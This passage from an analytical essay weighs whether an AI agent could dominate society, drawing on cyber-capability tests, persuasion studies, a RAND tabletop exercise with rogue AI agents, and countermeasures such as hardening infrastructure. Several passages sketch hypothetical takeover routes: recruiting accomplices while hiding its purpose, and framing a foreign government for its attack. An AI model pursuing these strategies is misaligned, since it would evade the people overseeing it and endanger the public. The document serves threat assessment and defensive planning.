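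The low cost is the most worrying result for those concerned about dominance. At $168 each, 100,000 attacks of this difficulty would cost about $17 million, which many companies could afford. No human organisation could hire that many expert hackers. Copying a skilled AI can therefore provide numbers as well as intelligence, as Karnofsky predicted, at least for work done on computers.

This is still a long way from overpowering a defended society. An attacker who controls a company's research network has its secrets and can disrupt its work, but does not command an army or a police force. Victims can disconnect machines, restore backups and work on paper. Engadget mentions an AI-powered attack that took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. The attack harmed people but did not bring down the government. Simultaneous attacks on power, water and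 communications would be far more dangerous, since each is needed to repair the others, but none of AISI's tests measures how well a country could recover from that.

A lead in hacking may also be short. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the best ones, so comparable abilities should be widely available during 2027. Many attackers and defenders will then have them, which makes ordinary cyberattacks more likely but makes it harder for one agent to dominate by hacking alone, unless it uses its few months' lead to gain a more lasting advantage.

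Progress has been faster than the testers expected. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and in May it found that two new models had exceeded that trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports. This pace makes the absence of human defenders from the tests matter more, because AI systems may learn to cope with defenders before anyone has measured whether they can.

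### Persuading people

AI systems can also gain power by getting people to do things for them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Because people gave up something of value, the donations are better evidence than a change of opinion on a questionnaire.

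Giving money to a cause is still much easier than betraying one's country or opening a secure laboratory to a stranger. An AI looking for accomplices also risks being reported by anyone who refuses. Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to help and one in a hundred would alert the authorities. An AI that approached people one after another would have about a 9 per cent chance of finding an accomplice before somebody reported it. If it became three times as persuasive, its chance would rise to 23 per cent. The AI could do better by choosing its targets carefully, hiding its purpose or asking each person for something that looked innocent. But it would usually need more than one accomplice.

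Open persuasion carries less risk, since an AI that helped a politician win an election would break no law in many countries. The winner might then give the AI or its owner more power. But rivals could use persuasive AI too, and voters who heard several equally skilled persuaders might be no easier to control than they are now. Persuasion leads to dominance most easily if one agent has much better AI than its rivals or controls what people see.

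### Laboratory work

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, AI did not significantly help novices do biological laboratory work. Earlier evidence had shown that AI models contain a lot of biological knowledge, but that knowledge did not translate directly into practical success. This is what one would expect if handling delicate materials takes practice as well as knowledge.

A trial that finds "no significant benefit" can still have missed a moderate one if it had few participants or if most of them failed with or without help. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those available now. An agent trying to dominate the world might employ experts under false pretences or take control of automated equipment instead of relying on novices, and the trial tested neither. The result is a good reason not to assume that knowledge quickly becomes physical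 ability, but it is weak evidence that AI would remain unable to turn one into the other.

### How officials responded to a simulated attack

Collective resistance also depends on whether people can recognise an attack and agree on a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND ran the same scenario four times with different players. About 50 people, roughly a third of them current or former US government officials, played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis.

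Each run lasted two hours. In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had occurred around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate or reveal their goals.

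The players' decisions in the first half depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further moves, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

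An AI could exploit this by making its attack look like the work of a foreign government. Even a week of misplaced suspicion might help agents that spread in hours, and a military response might destroy the trust that governments would need later. The players therefore looked for measures that would be useful no matter who was to blame. They suggested strengthening defences for essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

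They were unsure how to do the last of these. The government had no list of the most vulnerable machines and could not easily shut them down. It would need help from the companies that made and operated them, including some abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an AI that had taken over a machine's software could ignore an order sent through it. Others worried about security and civil rights. Remote off switches controlled by one authority would also be an attractive target, because whoever seized them could disable everyone else's machines.

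Many players thought that a rogue AI might be nearly impossible to counter once it had spread so widely. The scenario assumed that the AI had already spread, so their judgement doesn't show how likely that is. The exercise was also short, and many of the players were analysts who work on AI. The exercise is better evidence that the United States lacked a plan in 2025 than that no plan could work.

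### Drastic technical responses

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. The United States could try to disable electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shut down the internet everywhere, or release specialised AI systems to hunt the rogue one. He concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

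All three could also do great harm. The nuclear option could wreck power supplies that people need to survive and to fight back, and other countries might mistake it for an attack and retaliate. Cutting off the internet would disrupt essential services everywhere and probably still leave some connections working. The hunting AI might itself escape control or have unintended effects.

These conclusions apply to measures that one country could take alone, at short notice and across the world. Vermeer leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, but expects some of them to be an important part of any real response. A government that acted early, while an AI was running in only a few places, would have better options than one that had to reach every computer on Earth. He therefore gives priority to preventing such a situation and planning with other countries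 beforehand.

### Hardening society beforehand

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare for advanced AI without depending on winning the race to build it or on slowing it down. It recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The leader in AI would have a less decisive advantage if its rivals could survive its first attack.

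Another RAND researcher, Brian Jackson, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience can also help a country compete. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because failures can combine in ways that nobody foresees. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common, and thinks the countries that do best will be those that keep most of AI's benefits after subtracting the damage.

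A follower might overtake a leader in this way. Suppose AI brings each of two countries benefits worth 10 a year. The leader loses 6 of that each year to accidents and attacks, while the follower starts three years later but loses only 3 a year. The follower draws level in the seventh year. It can catch up only if the leader has not used its three-year head start to dominate it, and Jackson deliberately focuses on less extreme futures.

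Haigh advises organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, repair software flaws within hours, keep tested backups and practise responding to attacks. He says none of this is new. People already know how to do it, but many organisations still haven't. Jackson recommends that individuals, companies and local governments prepare alongside the state, as they did in civil defence programmes.

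People could also be harder to manipulate if important actions required several of them to agree. If five guards had to agree, and an AI had an independent 30 per cent chance of persuading each one, its chance of persuading all five would be only 0.24 per cent. But if any false order or threat that worked on one guard also worked on the others, the chance would still be 30 per cent. Five guards with different employers and sources of information would therefore be a better protection than five who all relied on the same screen.

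Critics of hardening doubt that familiar safeguards, which have failed against people, would stop a superintelligence. The Stuxnet worm, for instance, reached Iranian machines that were not connected to the internet. Defenders also have a great deal to protect, including food, water, hospitals, weapons and every vehicle that software can control, while an attacker may need only a few weak points. Strengthening all of this could take years, but an intelligence explosion might last only months. Some attacks might also use technology that nobody had prepared for.

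The time needed to build safeguards is a stronger objection than their past failures. A safeguard that sometimes fails can still delay an attack and give people a chance to notice it, and several imperfect safeguards can be much better than one. But people may not build them in time, as Yudkowsky objected to Buterin. Many of these safeguards would also protect against criminals, hostile states and ordinary accidents, so a government could justify them without first estimating how likely AI is to try to take over.
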